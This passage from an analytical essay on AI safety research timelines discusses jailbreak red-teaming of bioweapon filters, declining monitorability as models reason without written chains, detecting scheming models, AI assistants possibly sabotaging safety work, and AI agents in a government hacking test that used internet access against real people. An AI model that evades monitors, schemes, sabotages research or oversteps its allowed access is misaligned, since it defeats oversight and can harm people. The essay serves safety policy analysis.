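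| Anthropic, February 2026 | An in-house method that finds jailbreaks as well as all its outside bounty hunters together | By 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Anthropic, by May 2026 | Systematic alignment assessments and checks on training data | By 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Lifland, December 2026 | Knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI | More than a year or two away, even with AI help | Too early to judge |

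Clymer's two estimates are compatible because they are based on different standards. Greenblatt suggests that high assurance might mean a total existential risk below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. Being 90% confident leaves up to a 10% chance of being wrong, which is 40 times as high.

A single estimate can also be mistaken for several. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* states that "AI companies project" it will take five to ten years before anyone can reliably understand model internals, and cites Amodei. But Amodei was describing a personal bet that the technology would get there *within* that time on its current trajectory.

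The 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met. No developer has published a rate of missed problems low enough to justify the word "reliably", and the tools did poorly in AuditBench's trials, though the investigator in those trials was weak. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This change probably helps with the 2027 goal, which needs practical detectors, but it makes the full "MRI" less likely to arrive on time unless others take up the long-term research.

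Only Anthropic's goals have results here. The company had "moderate confidence" in its jailbreak-finding method and finished nearly three months early. It did less well on its alignment goal. It used interpretability in its assessments, but tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. Two goals are a tiny sample, but the jailbreak goal had a clearer test of success, which may help explain why it was finished early. Missing a target also has few consequences because, as the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out, the roadmap contains public goals rather than commitments.

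Greenblatt also predicted that companies wouldn't stop unilaterally just because they couldn't make a high-assurance case, and so far that has been correct. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training since then, but only by weeks, and neither has promised to wait for such a case.

### Why the research may be too slow

The length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up, according to the AI Security Institute. Suppose the length doubles every four months and researchers need a year to validate a monitor. By the time they finish, models can complete tasks eight times as long, and the researchers may have to validate the monitor again.

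Companies are also building models faster. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did last year.

Monitoring, meanwhile, has been getting worse. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that the institute's tests of unreleased models showed many of these foundations weakening, some faster than it had expected. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the institute has told British policymakers that monitoring is developing too slowly to keep up with the models. Anthropic sees a similar trend in its own products. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better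 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Any estimate has to allow for changes in the amount of work left. When a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability, and needs evidence about safeguards instead. If the model then learns to hide its reasoning, the developer loses some of that evidence too. Researchers can make steady progress on each problem and still have more work left at the end of the year than at the start.

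However, the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards seemed to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Both findings could be right, because a filter can become harder to break while the model behind it becomes harder to monitor.

It is difficult to say whether capability or safety is progressing faster, because the two have no common unit. Task length could serve as one. Researchers could plot, over time, the longest task a model can complete and the longest task on which a monitor still catches nearly all misbehaviour, and see whether the gap is growing. Nobody appears to publish such a comparison regularly.

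### How much AI can speed it up

The best argument for shorter estimates is that AI systems now do much of the research themselves. Anthropic's early finish is an example. The company had been paying outsiders to find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It then gave its automated system the same eight questions the outsiders had been given, against three generations of filters. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 resulting contests and tied the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months.

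But in this kind of work it is easy to tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, testers can see whether a jailbreak gets past a filter. In safety research, the same speed should carry over to attacking safeguards, building models with hidden faults for auditors to find, and running large blind trials. These tasks are a considerable part of the work the field still needs.

It carries over much less well to detecting whether a frontier model is scheming, because nobody has the right answer to score against. An AI researcher could produce a hundred plausible detectors in a week, but people would still have to work out which ones would catch a model that is really scheming. The AI agents that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in made mistakes and were overconfident, even though they were investigating events that had already happened.

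If AI speeds up only some steps of the research, the remaining steps limit how quickly it can be finished. For example, suppose a two-year project is half running experiments and half interpreting the results. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project still takes about 13 months.

Another problem is whether people can trust the AI systems that help with the research. Greenblatt imagined a year with AI systems that triple the pace of research, then a year with systems that multiply it by ten, with half the benefit lost to delays and other friction. That would add about six years' worth of research, about five of them from the faster systems. A developer would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the work, which requires its own safety case. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.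 If Claude were the kind of model the assessment is meant to rule out, its approval would be very weak evidence of safety.

Faster research also helps the people building more capable models. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those working on AI. Safety research will catch up with capabilities research only if AI speeds it up more, or if companies deliberately assign more AI work to it. Unless companies step in, capabilities research seems more likely to pull ahead, because it usually has a score to improve.

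### People, money and access

There seems to be no current total for the number of people working on this field's problems or for their funding. The clearest recent staffing figure comes from *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), which describes Anthropic's plan to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. The other figures are smaller or older. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and the British government's fund of about £27 million went to projects chosen by February 2026.

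A hundred people is a large staff for work on safety cases. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, so 100 people could in principle do 300 reviews of that size in a year. But Anthropic's engineers will work for the company whose models need reviewing, and more staff can't make up for evidence that reviewers aren't allowed to see.

Government testers have more independence but limited capacity. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and put several teams to work on security. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.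 Strengthening security was the right decision, but it left the institute without some of its most informative tests of dangerous abilities for several weeks.

Access could improve faster than staffing, because a company can simply decide to grant it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring all frontier companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how to fund such evaluators and protect their independence. Until other companies follow, researchers will learn far more about Anthropic's models than about anyone else's.

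### Waiting for the science or slowing down first

If the missing research took only a few months, companies could reasonably hold back each dangerous model until the research was finished, but if it takes many years, someone has to decide what happens in the meantime.

Competition makes this decision harder. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. All of the estimates for superhuman AI are longer than that lead. Lifland therefore thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough to make the right choices, and calls stopping infeasible and undesirable.

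Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to do research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland has modelled what each measure would do if companies kept to it. The model's median delays are very uncertain.

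| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days in Lifland's model, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The pause does give safety staff six more weeks before this particular model exists.

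In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants companies to stop altogether and finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for illustration that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The waits would then add at most 84 days in total.

One serious argument for slowing down later instead of now is that, if AI is going to do much of the safety research, researchers would have better AI assistants during a later pause. Westover accepts that this might be true of security, where more capable models could help to protect the company's systems, but compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A company that pauses late also depends on assistants that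 are more likely to be dangerous.

Because the estimates are so poor, slowing down work on the most capable models until the science exists seems safer than relying on a guess about when the research will finish. A coding agent with a few fixed tools doesn't need the same treatment, since a developer might be able to make a defensible safety case for it with existing methods.

A slowdown that starts before the science is ready needs a rule for when it can end. Westover wants an international ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, but people could argue for years about whether that science exists. Governments would do better to specify in advance which results would end the slowdown, such as a low rate of missed scheming models in large blind audits. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or to explain why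 it decided against one.
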